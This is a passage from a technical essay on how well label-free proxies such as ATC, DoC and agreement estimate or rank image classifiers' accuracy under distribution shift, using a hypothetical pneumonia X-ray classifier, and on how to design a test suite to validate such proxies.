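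| New hospital, if label shift | 60 | 10 | 30 | 90% |

In both cases the new hospital has 70 X-rays with a shadow and 30 without. Under covariate shift, half the patients with shadows are ill, as at the old hospital. Under label shift, all the ill patients and a quarter of the healthy ones have shadows, also as at the old hospital.

A proxy uses the classifier, the target images and the labelled source data. These are the same in both cases, so it must give the same estimate whether the accuracy is 65 or 90 per cent. An estimate of 77.5 per cent minimises the worst-case error, but it is still 12.5 points off in either case, and more X-rays would not reduce that error. The ranking of classifiers can also change. A classifier that labels everyone ill scores 35 per cent under covariate shift and 60 under label shift, while one that labels everyone healthy scores 65 and 40.

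The general proof uses the same idea. If two relations between picture and label both fit the data, one can always construct a classifier whose error differs between them. (For their own example, a mixture of two Gaussian clouds, Garg and colleagues state that covariate shift and label shift give every classifier different errors. A sign is wrong in the last line of that derivation, and some classifiers have the same error under both. The impossibility result needs only one classifier for which the errors differ, so it stands.)

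The theorem applies to both corrupted and natural pictures. The person who programs a corruption knows that the labels have stayed the same, but covariate shift determines accuracy only if every kind of target picture also occurs in the source. Heavily blurred frogs do not occur in CIFAR-10's training data, so the good results on corruptions must depend on how networks happen to behave on unfamiliar pictures.

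### Lost evidence

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as pictures become less like the training data, a network's outputs drift towards the best answer it could give without seeing the picture. For a classifier, this answer is the class proportions in the training data, which are 10 per cent for each class in CIFAR-10.

They also examined the networks' layers, each of which multiplies its input by weights and adds constants. When they added noise to CIFAR-10 pictures or rotated handwritten digits, the multiplied part shrank in the later layers because the features no longer lay in the directions to which the weights respond. The output then came mostly from the constants, which on their own produced something close to the class proportions.

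Suppose that the logit of the correct class is 6 above nine equal rivals. The confidence is

$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+9}\approx0.98.$$

If the picture's contribution shrinks to half, the lead is 3 and the confidence is 0.69. Confidence falls to 0.33 at a quarter and to 0.10 when the picture contributes nothing, which is also the accuracy of guessing among ten equally common classes. Confidence and accuracy are therefore close on clean pictures and equal when the picture contributes nothing. They can differ in between, but if both fall steadily, confidence will still rank the corrupted sets correctly by accuracy.

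Heavy corruption can make the correct answer uncertain. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses corruptions to create this uncertainty, because a wrong label can be plausible for a corrupted picture. For example, a picture may still be labeled "cat" when a person could no longer be sure that the animal isn't a dog, so a classifier should be less confident.

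Shifts other than corruptions can also remove evidence. Kang and colleagues saw the same drift on ImageNet-Rendition, ImageNet-Sketch, Office-Home and two of the BREEDS datasets. This loss could also explain why proxies do well on ObjectNet, since an odd viewpoint may hide an object's familiar parts without making it look like something else. That is a guess, because Kang and colleagues did not test ObjectNet.

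This explanation fits TinyImageNet-C less well. It describes one network tested on steadily worse pictures, whereas ODP-Bench ranked 109 networks on TinyImageNet-C. Confidence can rank these networks only if it falls at a similar rate in each of them for the same loss of accuracy, and training on distorted pictures, as with AugMix, can change how a network responds to corruption. Unfamiliar pictures also do not always contain less evidence. Deng and Zheng's objects on plain backgrounds looked unlike the training scenes but were easy to classify.

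The constant answer could do harm at the hospital. If 5 per cent of the training patients had pneumonia, a network with no evidence left to use will classify every patient as healthy with a confidence of 0.95. In a winter when 30 per cent are ill, it will be right only 70 per cent of the time. Kang and colleagues assume little label shift, and they report adversarial images, which are altered to fool a network, as an exception to the drift toward the constant answer. As well as lacking evidence for the right class, an adversarial image contains features that the network treats as evidence for a wrong one.

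### Misleading evidence

A background can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Garg and colleagues study this in a model with two classes, 1 and −1, and two features. The reliable feature $x_{\text{inv}}$ lies between $\gamma$ and $c$ for class 1 and between $-c$ and $-\gamma$ for class −1, with all values in the range equally likely, so its sign always gives the correct class. The spurious feature $x_{\text{sp}}$ is either 1 or −1. It matches the class in a share $p$ of the source pictures and a different share $p'$ of the target pictures. A linear classifier computes

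$$z=w_{\text{inv}}x_{\text{inv}}+w_{\text{sp}}x_{\text{sp}},$$

predicts the sign of $z$, and has confidence $1/(1+e^{-|z|})$.

In a photograph, the reliable feature could be the animal and the spurious one the background. This example uses $\gamma=0.1$, $c=1.1$, $w_{\text{inv}}=4$ and $w_{\text{sp}}=2$. If the background matches the correct class, the two terms have the same sign, so the classifier is always right and its confidence is at least 0.92. If the background matches the wrong class, the classifier is wrong whenever the magnitude of the animal feature is below 0.5, which happens in 40 per cent of such pictures. The table gives the results in per cent.

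| Pictures with a matching background | True accuracy | AC | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (source) | 96 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| 50 | 80 | 85 | 86 | 80 |
| 10 | 64 | 75 | 75 | 64 |
| 10, with animals harder to recognise | 28 | 69 | 69 | 46 |

On the source data, average confidence is within one percentage point of accuracy. When only 10 per cent of the backgrounds match, accuracy has fallen by 32 points but confidence by only 21. Agreement is an even worse proxy if two networks have learned to rely on the same cue. If a second copy of the network has $w_{\text{sp}}=2.2$, the two copies are wrong on 36 and 40.5 per cent of the pictures in the third row but disagree on only 4.5 per cent.

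ATC's estimate is exact in the first three rows. It sets its threshold at $|z|=0.8$, a confidence of 0.69. Of the pictures with misleading backgrounds, 40 per cent fall below the threshold, and the classifier gets the same share wrong. Half of these errors lie above the threshold, but an equal number of correct answers lie below it. No picture with a matching background falls below the threshold, so ATC's two kinds of mistake cancel for any $p'$.

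In the last row, the animal's feature reaches 0.6 instead of 1.1. The classifier now gets 80 per cent of the pictures with misleading backgrounds wrong, but only 60 per cent of these pictures fall below the threshold, so ATC overestimates accuracy by 18 points. Garg and colleagues point out this failure themselves. In their simulations of the simpler change, in which only $p'$ varies, ATC was correct and AC, DoC and disagreement were wrong, as in the first three rows. Reweighting could also recover the true accuracy, but the result depended heavily on how they divided the confidences into bins.

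Waterbirds is the obvious test of this mechanism, but the results fit it only in part. Yu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.825 for DoC on this dataset and only 0.219 for ATC. The model can account for DoC's result. If one classifier relies half as much on the background, with $w_{\text{sp}}=1$, its confidence falls by 14 points instead of 21 and its accuracy by 12 instead of 32, so DoC correctly ranks it first. But under the model, ATC should also have ranked the classifiers well. ATC is exact in the model partly because the two classes are mirror images of each other, and real waterbirds and landbirds may not have this symmetry.

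Nine of the ten proxies work on NICO++, so a new background does not in itself make proxies unreliable. This makes sense if the backgrounds in NICO++ are not strongly associated with particular classes, because networks would then gain little by relying on them. On Camelyon17, agreement ranked the classifiers backwards, which would fit the model if the weaker networks all treat a hospital's staining as a sign of tumour or of healthy tissue.

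Overconfident classifiers can still be ranked well. Yu and colleagues found that calibration was much worse on RxRx1 than on ImageNet-Rendition, but agreement ranked the classifiers better on RxRx1 (0.979 against 0.926). This is not very surprising, because the line-based agreement method uses predicted classes, not confidences. Still, a large calibration error is not enough to predict that a proxy will fail.

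### Changed proportions and changed answers

Label shift can lower accuracy without making any image harder to classify. Suppose the pneumonia classifier misses 40 per cent of ill patients and wrongly flags 2 per cent of healthy ones. Its accuracy falls from 96.1 per cent to 86.6 per cent when the share of patients who are ill rises from 5 per cent to 30 per cent.

If nothing else has changed, the hospital can detect this without labels. The classifier used to flag 4.9 per cent of X-rays and now flags 19.4 per cent. Write $\pi$ for the share of ill patients, and solve

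$$0.6\,\pi+0.02\,(1-\pi)=0.194,$$

which gives $\pi=0.3$. The hospital can then weight the classifier's source errors by the new class proportions, as Garg and colleagues describe, and recover the 86.6 per cent. COT's trouble with label shift therefore doesn't come from a lack of information in the pictures. The correction has its own weakness, since a new scanner might change the 40 and the 2 per cent as well.

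Label shift is consistent with the strongly negative correlations of COT and COTT on the three subgroup datasets. It can't explain the results on Camelyon17, because, as Miller and colleagues note, each class makes up half of both the training and the test data. This balance suits COT, which was the best proxy there.

Concept shift is worse, because it can occur without any change in the images. Suppose the classifier labels some X-rays healthy, which is correct by the old standard, but the new hospital's radiologists record them as pneumonia. If these make up 10 per cent of the new hospital's X-rays, accuracy drops by 10 points and no proxy changes. It is unclear how often this happens in the benchmarks. Earlier researchers measured less concept shift in NICO++, which is consistent with the good results there, but no dataset in ODP-Bench keeps the images fixed and changes only the labels.

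Wrong labels can look like concept shift. In iWildCam, an annotation can cover a whole burst of frames, so some frames are labelled with an animal that had already left. Miller and colleagues re-evaluated their models on a cleaner set, keeping only frames labelled as empty and frames in which a separate animal detector was at least 95 per cent confident. The $R^2$ between source and target performance rose by only one or two points, so these errors explain little of the scatter.

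### Narrow range and small test sets

Some low correlations may have nothing to do with how a shift affects classifiers. Suppose that the true accuracies of a pool have standard deviation $s_A$ and that a proxy adds independent errors with standard deviation $s_E$. The ordinary correlation between proxy and accuracy is then

$$r=\frac{s_A}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_E^2}}.$$

If the proxy's errors are 2 points, $r$ is 0.98 when the accuracies vary by 10 points and 0.45 when they vary by 1, even though the proxy is equally precise in both cases.

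The same 57 networks may have had more similar accuracies on CIFAR-10.1 than on CIFAR-10-C, which could account for part of the drop in correlation. It would also help explain why the correlations on CIFAR-10.1 were mediocre when Miller and colleagues found an $R^2$ of 0.995 for source accuracy on the same images. Their 1,060 models included methods much weaker than modern networks, and a wide range of accuracies makes a close fit easier.

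A narrow range of accuracies doesn't explain the RxRx1 results well. ATC's correlation there is 0.983 and DoC's is −0.738, for the same classifiers with the same accuracies. Narrowing the range pulls a useful proxy's correlation towards zero but doesn't make it strongly negative. On ImageNet-V2, agreement has a correlation of 0.996 and MaNo 0.149. A narrow range lowers the correlation more for a proxy with large errors, so it may partly explain MaNo's result, but the classifiers differed enough for some proxies to rank them. The range is very wide on Camelyon17, where Miller and colleagues' networks with 95 per cent source accuracy spread over some 45 points at the new hospital.

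When a test set is small, even the measured true accuracy is noisy. An accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ independent pictures has a standard error of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. With 2,000 pictures, about the size of CIFAR-10.2, the standard error is 0.8 points at 85 per cent accuracy. With CelebA's 180 pictures, it is 3.7 points at 50 per cent accuracy.

These figures exaggerate the noise in a ranking, because all the classifiers see the same pictures. An unusually hard sample lowers every accuracy and may leave the order alone. Only the pictures that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong affect a comparison. If A alone is right on a share $b$ and B alone on a share $c$, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

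$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose A scores 86 per cent and B 85 per cent on the same 2,000 pictures, where only A is right on 3 per cent of them ($b=0.03$) and only B on 2 per cent ($c=0.02$). The standard error of A's lead is 0.5 points, whereas treating the two accuracies as independent would give 1.1. The one-point lead is twice its standard error, which is fairly good evidence that A is better.

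Noise can matter on CelebA, but it doesn't explain the Waterbirds results, where the correlations range from −0.960 for COT to 0.825 for DoC on the same 642 images. Noise is negligible on TinyImageNet-C, which has 150,000 corrupted images at the severity Yu and colleagues tested.

Camelyon17 is harder to judge because its 85,054 test patches come from only ten slides. Miller and colleagues suspected that the resulting similarity between patches contributed to the erratic accuracies, and they imitated it with CIFAR-10 by making many altered copies of a few pictures. Target accuracy varied more between models when the test set was built this way, and the effect was much larger than for the training set. So some of the spread on Camelyon17, and perhaps some of agreement's negative correlation, may be specific to those ten slides, and another ten from the same hospital could give a different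 ranking.

### Whether "synthetic" and "natural" are the right categories

Waterbirds is one of the 25 natural datasets in ODP-Bench, but Yu and colleagues call it half-synthetic. Proxies do worse on it than on most of the other datasets because the birds are linked to their backgrounds, and such a link can be programmed as easily as it can arise at a camera site. Similarly, Gaussian noise is synthetic whether or not its covariance matches that of the CIFAR-10 images, but source accuracy predicted target accuracy much better when it did. Miller and colleagues found an $R^2$ of 0.975 between source and target accuracy for a shift between two sets of computer-rendered objects with different background textures.

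The terms "corruption" and "natural shift" carry some information, since a standard corruption keeps the labels and class proportions fixed and a natural shift may not. "Natural" is therefore a reasonable warning that a proxy may fail, but it is a poor substitute for knowing what changed. Going by the label alone, ObjectNet and NICO++ would seem risky and TinyImageNet-C would seem safe.

Miller and colleagues suggest describing shifts by the process that generates them, and one of their theorems hints at which feature of the process matters. They take two Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. The shift multiplies the means by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, and pushes the classes a distance $\beta$ in a random direction, opposite ways for the two classes. For a linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, with probability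 at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Big|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_T)-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_S)\Big|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

With 100,000 dimensions and $\delta=0.05$, the square root is less than 0.01, so a shift in a random direction barely changes the relation between source and target accuracy. But the relation can break down completely if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction.

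The theorem covers linear classifiers and source accuracy, not deep networks or the other proxies, so it supports only an analogy. Fog has no particular connection to the shortcuts a classifier has learned. A move to a place where animals appear against different backgrounds is not adversarial, but it changes a cue that many of the classifiers may rely on. By this account, a shift is dangerous when it breaks a shortcut that the classifiers share, whether a program or a change of hospital causes it.

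The table of shadows shows that the hospital can't recover the mechanism from unlabelled X-rays alone. But it may know from other sources, for example, whether the scanner is new, whether a different clinic now refers the patients, and whether its radiologists define pneumonia the same way as those who labelled the training data. It would have reason to distrust COT if the referring clinic has changed, and to distrust every proxy if the definition of pneumonia differs.

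## A test suite that could establish a proxy's reliability

Naturally shifted test sets are expensive to collect and label. If a better choice of corruptions could stand in for them, developers could test proxies far more cheaply. Two studies measured a related question, whether ImageNet classifiers that cope with corruptions also cope with natural shifts, so they bear on proxies only indirectly.

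### Whether better corruptions would be enough

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 classifiers under 213 test conditions, including 38 corruptions and seven natural shifts. A classifier that is more accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures usually does better on shifted ones too, and the team wanted to remove this effect. They took 78 classifiers with ordinary training and fitted a line $\beta$, on a logit scale, that predicts target accuracy from source accuracy. A classifier's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

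$$\mathrm{Acc}_T-\beta(\mathrm{Acc}_S).$$

If the line predicts 70 per cent and the classifier reaches 72, its effective robustness is 2 points. The team computed this for every corruption and every natural shift, then correlated the corruption values with the natural-shift values across the classifiers that had special training or extra data. The table gives some of the correlations. The first video column uses single frames, and the second uses the worst frame near each one.

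| Corruption | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | Video, single frame | Video, worst frame | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Brightness | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Brightness, saved as a JPEG | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| JPEG compression | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.43 | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| Contrast | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.61 | 0.14 |

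No corruption correlated highly with all seven natural shifts, and none had a correlation above 0.16 with ImageNet-A. The two brightness rows differ only in whether the team saved the brightened images to disk before classifying them. Saving them raised the correlation with ObjectNet from 0.11 to 0.48, so how images are stored can matter as much as which corruption is chosen.

Even a fairly high correlation doesn't mean that robustness to the corruption causes robustness to the natural shift. One network trained on pictures with altered saturation lost only 1 point under that corruption, while an ordinary network lost 12. Under the natural shift to video, they lost 18 and 19 points respectively.

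The correlations with ImageNet-V2 are low, but noise in the measured accuracies could hide part of a real relation, because effective robustness on that dataset ranges only from about −1.4 to 2.1 points.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, got a more favourable result by choosing corruptions systematically. They started with 40 candidates and measured how much training a network on one corruption in each pair protected it against the other. They grouped the corruptions by these overlaps into six categories, five of which roughly match spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour. They then generated thousands of random benchmarks, each with an equal number of corruptions from every category used. For 21 classifiers, they correlated the accuracy lost on each benchmark with the accuracy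 lost on five natural variants of ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Number of corruptions | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 categories, 3 corruptions from each | 6 | 0.668 |
| 6 categories, 1 from each | 6 | 0.716 |
| 6 categories, 2 from each | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 categories, 3 from each | 18 | 0.748 |

The two existing benchmarks in the comparison, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P (sequences of slightly altered pictures), averaged at most 0.702. Balance helped as well as variety, since the average for the 12-corruption benchmarks fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680 when Laugros and colleagues swapped corruptions to make them unbalanced. On ImageNet-V2, however, both existing benchmarks scored at least 0.857, higher than the 0.785 that the 18-corruption benchmarks reached.

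A correlation of 0.748 leaves about 44 per cent of the variance unexplained. It may also overstate how informative the corruptions are, because Laugros and colleagues did not adjust the loss of accuracy for source accuracy. Part of the correlation may come from more accurate classifiers losing less accuracy under every kind of shift. Although Laugros and colleagues describe the source accuracies as similar, the classifiers they compared range from a ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt-101 with extra pretraining, and Taori and colleagues list accuracies of about 70 and 84 per cent for networks of these two kinds.

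A developer who uses corruptions should therefore balance them across categories, but neither study supports using them alone. Corruptions also leave the patients, the class proportions and the labelling unchanged.

Corruptions are still useful because a developer can raise their severity step by step on the same pictures, which no natural shift allows, and see where a proxy stops tracking accuracy. They can also expose faults before anyone pays for new labels. For example, a developer who sees a correlation like MDE's −0.832 on CIFAR-10-C should check for a reversed sign. A poor result on corruptions justifies investigating the proxy but not rejecting it, because some proxies ranked ImageNet classifiers better on natural pictures than on corrupted ones.

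Corrupted-image benchmarks may also be informative about confidence. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and tested them on 172 pairs of source and target datasets. For most measures, testing on corrupted source images added little to testing on clean ones, but calibration on corrupted images predicted calibration on natural shifts clearly better than calibration on clean images did. This matters for AC and DoC, which depend on how overconfidence changes under shift.

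### The claim and the failure rule

A proxy that is reliable for one purpose can be useless for another, so the designers of a suite have to specify first which claim it will test. The limits in this table are only examples of what a hospital might choose.

| Claim | Test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy ranks classifiers | many classifiers on each target | its first choice is over 2 points less accurate than the best classifier |
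| The proxy estimates accuracy | each classifier on each target | the estimate is off by more than 5 points |
| The proxy raises an alarm | one classifier on many targets | it misses a fall of 10 points, or raises a false alarm in more than one stable month in ten |

When a proxy is used to rank models, the accuracy lost by choosing the model it ranks highest is more useful to a buyer than a rank correlation. A proxy used as an alarm needs limits on both missed drops in accuracy and false alarms.

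The developer should write these limits down before seeing any results. Yu and colleagues use a rank correlation of 0.7 as their limit, and ATC passes on 16 of their 25 natural datasets, but it would pass on only eight with a limit of 0.8. Both limits sound reasonable, so a developer who chose between them after seeing the results could describe ATC as working on most natural shifts or on fewer than a third.

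This rule, like several of those below, is an inference from weaknesses in the experiments, not a proposal by the teams that ran them.

### Different shifts for tuning and testing

The developer should use one group of shift families to make every choice in the proxy, including thresholds, the version of the confidence score, the normalisation and any regression line, and then test the finished proxy on other families. GdScore's threshold, for example, had little effect on CIFAR-10-C but a large effect on Office-31.

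The development group should include natural shifts too. Wenzel and colleagues found that a network's accuracy on other natural targets predicted its accuracy on a new target better than any measure taken on clean or corrupted source data. They recommend validating on held-out shifted data and advise against substituting corruptions for it. Their finding concerns labelled accuracy, so applying it to tuning proxies is a modest inference.

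Which shifts to hold out for testing depends on what the developer claims. If the claim is only that a proxy works at new hospitals, the developer can tune it at some hospitals and test it at others. A claim about natural shifts in general requires holding out whole families of shifts, for example by tuning on shifts between cameras and between years, then testing on shifts between hospitals. If data is scarce, the developer can hold out each family in turn, but must repeat all the tuning each time. If the developer changes the proxy because of disappointing test results, the next version needs new test shifts, because the old ones have become development shifts.

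It also helps to check that each "natural shift" is actually a shift. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) sensibly reports natural and synthetic shifts separately, but its natural shift for CIFAR-100 is the standard CIFAR-100 test set. Good results on that set show only that a proxy works when there is no shift.

### Several hospitals, cameras and years

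Yu and colleagues argue for testing many types of shift, and experiments by Wenzel and colleagues support this. Calibration measures had a strong positive correlation with target accuracy on TerraInc's camera locations but a strong negative one on FMoW's satellite images, so testing on only one of these datasets would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

Each family also needs several independent instances, because a single hospital can't show how much hospitals differ. Existing datasets supply these unevenly:

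| Family | Labelled data | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Camelyon17 | five hospitals, one of them for the final test |
| Cameras | iWildCam | 48 test cameras and 32 for validation |
| Regions and years | FMoW | five regions, with test images from 2016–2018 |
| Subgroups | Waterbirds, CelebA, CheXpert | one subgroup in each |
| Class proportions | any labelled target | as many mixtures as the developer cares to draw |

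Hospitals and subgroups are the weakest entries in the suite, but they matter most for the pneumonia classifiers. Regions and years are hard to separate in FMoW. SVSF, a dataset of storefront pictures that Laugros and colleagues cite, varies the camera, year and country, so it might help separate these causes.

The developer can test different class proportions without collecting new images, by drawing sets with 5, 15 and 30 per cent ill patients from a labelled target and running the proxy on each. Li and colleagues went further in some of their tests and kept only the two rarest classes. It would be best to draw such sets at every hospital in the suite, since a new hospital can differ in both its machines and its share of ill patients at once. Sets drawn from the same hospital share images, however, so they don't count as extra hospitals.

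No proxy can detect a change in labelling standards, but the hospital can check for one by having its own radiologists relabel a sample of the source X-rays.

### A varied pool of classifiers

Results can depend on which classifiers are in the pool. Across all the specially trained classifiers that Taori and colleagues tested, robustness to corruptions correlated at 0.35 with robustness on ImageNet-Rendition. Among those with robustness training other than adversarial training, the correlation was 0.76. A proxy's correlation could change with the pool in the same way, though their study involved no proxies.

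The pool of classifiers should mix architectures, pretraining and training methods. Wenzel and colleagues used nine architectures, with and without extra distortion of the training images, and trained some on only ten examples per class. Copies of one network trained from different random seeds should count as roughly one classifier. The developer should also record which networks were trained on corrupted images, since Taori and colleagues report that training on one corruption mostly makes a network robust to that corruption only.

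Some of the classifiers should rely on a known shortcut. A developer could print a small marker on 90 per cent of the pneumonia X-rays and 10 per cent of the healthy ones, train some networks on them, and then reverse the proportions in the target data. Comparing each network's accuracy with and without the markers shows how heavily it relies on them. This proposal is an inference from the failures on Waterbirds and CelebA, where researchers know the shortcut but can't set its strength so precisely. A hospital should know whether a proxy ranks the marker-dependent networks highest before using it.

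### Counting shifts instead of pictures

The results should list the proxy's error on every shift and identify the largest. Suppose a proxy's estimates at six hospitals are off by 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 16 points. The mean absolute error is 5 points, which overstates the error at five of the hospitals and greatly understates it at the sixth.

The uncertainty of that average also depends on what one resamples. With 10,000 labelled X-rays per hospital and accuracy near 80 per cent, each accuracy has a standard error of 0.4 points. If a developer repeatedly redraws the X-rays within each hospital, the average error will seem uncertain by only about 0.2 points. But the proxy's users will be at other hospitals, so the developer should redraw the hospitals, taking six at random with replacement each time. The standard error is then about 2 points. A third of the redrawn sets leave out the worst hospital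 altogether,

$$\left(\tfrac56\right)^6\approx0.33,$$

and their average error is only about 3 points. Six hospitals are too few for a precise interval, but a rough interval that covers the right kind of uncertainty is better than a precise one that doesn't.

Where shifts are related, like the sets in CIFAR-10-Warehouse, the developer should redraw them in groups.

### Baselines, including a few labels

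A proxy is worth using only if it does better than simpler methods. For ranking classifiers, the first method to compare it with is source accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues found that source accuracy predicted target accuracy better than any other measure they took on the source data. In some of their 172 source-target pairs, target accuracy rose steadily with source accuracy. In others, networks with nearly equal source accuracy differed widely on the target, or there was no clear trend. Target accuracy never tended to fall as source accuracy rose, so choosing the classifier with the best source accuracy was never systematically harmful, though it sometimes didn't help.

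The study did not test proxies such as ATC that use unlabelled target pictures, so it doesn't show whether source accuracy would predict target accuracy better than they do, but a developer could use its method to find out. For each pair of datasets, the team fitted a line from source accuracy to target accuracy, then correlated the part of target accuracy that the line left unexplained with each of the other measures. Accuracy on corrupted pictures had looked like a strong predictor, but most of its value disappeared after this adjustment. A proxy that merely repeats source accuracy would score close to zero on this test.

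Average confidence is the second baseline, since it beat the fitted distance measures on Guillory and colleagues' natural shifts.

The third is a small random sample of labelled target pictures. If the true accuracy is $a$ and someone labels $n$ pictures, the average error of the measured accuracy is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

At 80 per cent accuracy, this gives:

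| Random labels | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| 20 | 7.1 points |
| 40 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points |
| 250 | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0 points |

So 40 labels are enough for a mean absolute error of about 5 points, and a radiologist might label 40 X-rays in an afternoon. The sample's error, unlike any proxy's, depends only on the accuracy and the number of labels, whatever caused the shift. With 40 labels and 80 per cent accuracy, about one sample in a hundred is off by more than 15 points. On the real scans of stroke lesions, the proxies of Li and colleagues were off by more than that on average, although they were estimating Dice scores, not accuracy.

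A small labelled sample is less useful for ranking classifiers of similar accuracy. Suppose classifier A alone is right on 10 per cent of the X-rays and classifier B alone is right on 5 per cent. A is then 5 points more accurate, but with 40 labelled X-rays the estimated difference has a standard error of about 6 points, and A will come out ahead in only about four samples in five. A good proxy could help a lot here.

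The choice needn't be between labels and no labels. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, combine a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones in a method called SSME. It works as follows:

1. Run all the classifiers on every example, so that each example becomes a point whose coordinates are the classifiers' scores.
2. Model the points as a mixture of clouds, one for each class. The labelled examples show which cloud belongs to which class, and the unlabelled ones help to find the clouds' shapes.
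3. For each unlabelled example, compute the probability of each class from its position, and draw a label at random with those probabilities.
4. Measure the classifiers' accuracy against the real and the drawn labels, and average over many draws.

With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, SSME's accuracy estimates were off by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 3.4 for the next best method. For a classifier with 80 per cent accuracy, matching that error with labels alone would take a random sample of about 450. SSME's error was 5.6 times smaller than the error from using the labels alone when there were 20 labels, but only 3.0 times smaller with 50 and 1.6 times smaller with 100.

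These results come from health records, written text and molecules, not images. The labelled and unlabelled examples also came from the same distribution, a condition a hospital can meet by labelling a random selection of its own X-rays. A more serious limitation is that the classifiers' training data generally came from this distribution too, so the experiments provide little evidence about classifiers that have moved to a new hospital. If all five classifiers treat a printed marker as a sign of pneumonia, the clouds may separate X-rays with markers from those without, and 20 labelled examples may be too few to correct this when 1,000 are unlabelled. Shanmugam and colleagues don't test this case, but a suite with marker-dependent networks could. It should include SSME or a similar method among its baselines.

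### What a perfect record would prove

Suppose that a proxy goes through 29 independent shifts, as many as there are datasets in ODP-Bench, without one failure. If it really fails on a share $q$ of all such shifts, the chance of a perfect record is $(1-q)^{29}$. The largest $q$ that still gives a perfect record at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

$$(1-q)^{29}=0.05,\qquad q=1-0.05^{1/29}\approx0.098.$$

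We can then say with 95 per cent confidence only that the proxy fails on at most about 10 per cent of such shifts. A hospital with a one in ten chance of a badly wrong estimate might reasonably prefer to label 40 X-rays. Lowering the limit to 5 per cent takes 59 shifts without a failure, and lowering it to 1 per cent takes 299. A single failure among the 29 shifts raises the limit from 10 to 15 per cent.

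The calculation assumes that the shifts are independent, but those in ODP-Bench are not, since eight of its 29 datasets test classifiers trained on ImageNet and another five test those trained on CIFAR-10. If the 29 datasets provided only as much evidence as ten independent shifts, a proxy that passed on all of them could still have a failure rate as high as 26 per cent.

It also assumes that the suite's shifts and future shifts are like random draws from the same population. But researchers choose benchmark datasets because they are available, difficult or interesting, and next year's scanner may be unlike any in the suite. Adding more tests doesn't remove this assumption. The assumption is easier to defend for a narrow claim, such as one about a single country's hospitals, because researchers could sample those hospitals at random, whereas they can't sample at random from all natural shifts.

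### How ATC measures up

ATC is a good candidate to test with such a suite, since it did well in several of the experiments and needs no training on shifted data. The table compares the existing evidence with the main requirements.

| Requirement | Basis | Evidence on ATC |
|---|---|---|
| A stated claim | inference | partly met: tests of estimation (Garg and colleagues) and ranking (Yu and colleagues), but not of an alarm |
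| Separate shifts for tuning | inference, supported by Wenzel and colleagues | mostly met: the threshold comes from source data, but the choice between confidence and entropy remains open |
| Many families | Yu and colleagues | met |
| Several instances in each | inference | not met for hospitals or subgroups |
| Varied classifiers | Yu and colleagues and Wenzel and colleagues | met on some datasets, but others have only two architectures |
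| Classifiers with known shortcuts | inference | partly met by the subgroup datasets |
| Every shift and the worst one | inference | met for ranking: the worst correlation is −0.095, on video frames |
| Resampled shifts | inference | not met |
| Failure rule fixed in advance | inference | unclear: the benchmark's limit is 0.7 |
| Source accuracy as a baseline | Wenzel and colleagues | not met for ranking |
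| Average confidence as a baseline | inference | met for estimation |
| Labelled sample as a baseline | inference | not met |

The missing items would matter more if ATC had passed on every dataset. With the limit at 0.7, it fails on nine of the 25 natural datasets, including Camelyon17, CheXpert and both wildlife camera datasets. These failures are enough to conclude, without further analysis of uncertainty, that ATC does not rank classifiers reliably under natural shifts in general.

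The evidence supports narrower claims better. ATC can handle at least one extreme change in class proportions, since its correlations stayed between 0.737 and 0.878 on the single-category PACS targets. It also ranked classifiers almost perfectly on later satellite images, where its accuracy estimates were off by 2.7 percentage points in Garg and colleagues' tests. At an accuracy of 53 per cent, matching that error would require labelling about 220 randomly chosen images for each target set, so ATC would spare someone who monitors many regions a worthwhile amount of labelling.

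The existing evidence is mostly discouraging for a hospital that wants to choose among five pneumonia classifiers. It also covers only one test hospital for tissue slides and one subgroup of chest X-ray patients, so data from several more hospitals could make it more or less encouraging.

### Whether such a suite would cost too much

Laugros and colleagues give the main objection to natural test data, which is that someone must find and label pictures from a distribution that existing datasets don't cover. A suite of 59 hospitals, with 400 labelled X-rays from each, would need 23,600 labels. With 400 X-rays, an accuracy near 80 per cent has a standard error of 2 points, which is just about precise enough to apply a 5-point failure rule to each hospital.

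The suite makes sense only if many people will use the proxy many times. A single hospital that wants to check one classifier once would do better to label 40 X-rays. Labeling the suite would cost as much as labeling 590 samples of 40, which is about what 50 hospitals would use in a year of monthly checks. A widely used proxy could therefore recover that cost within about a year, if it passes and is at least as accurate as the small samples it replaces. If it fails, the labels still show where, and other developers can test their own proxies on them.

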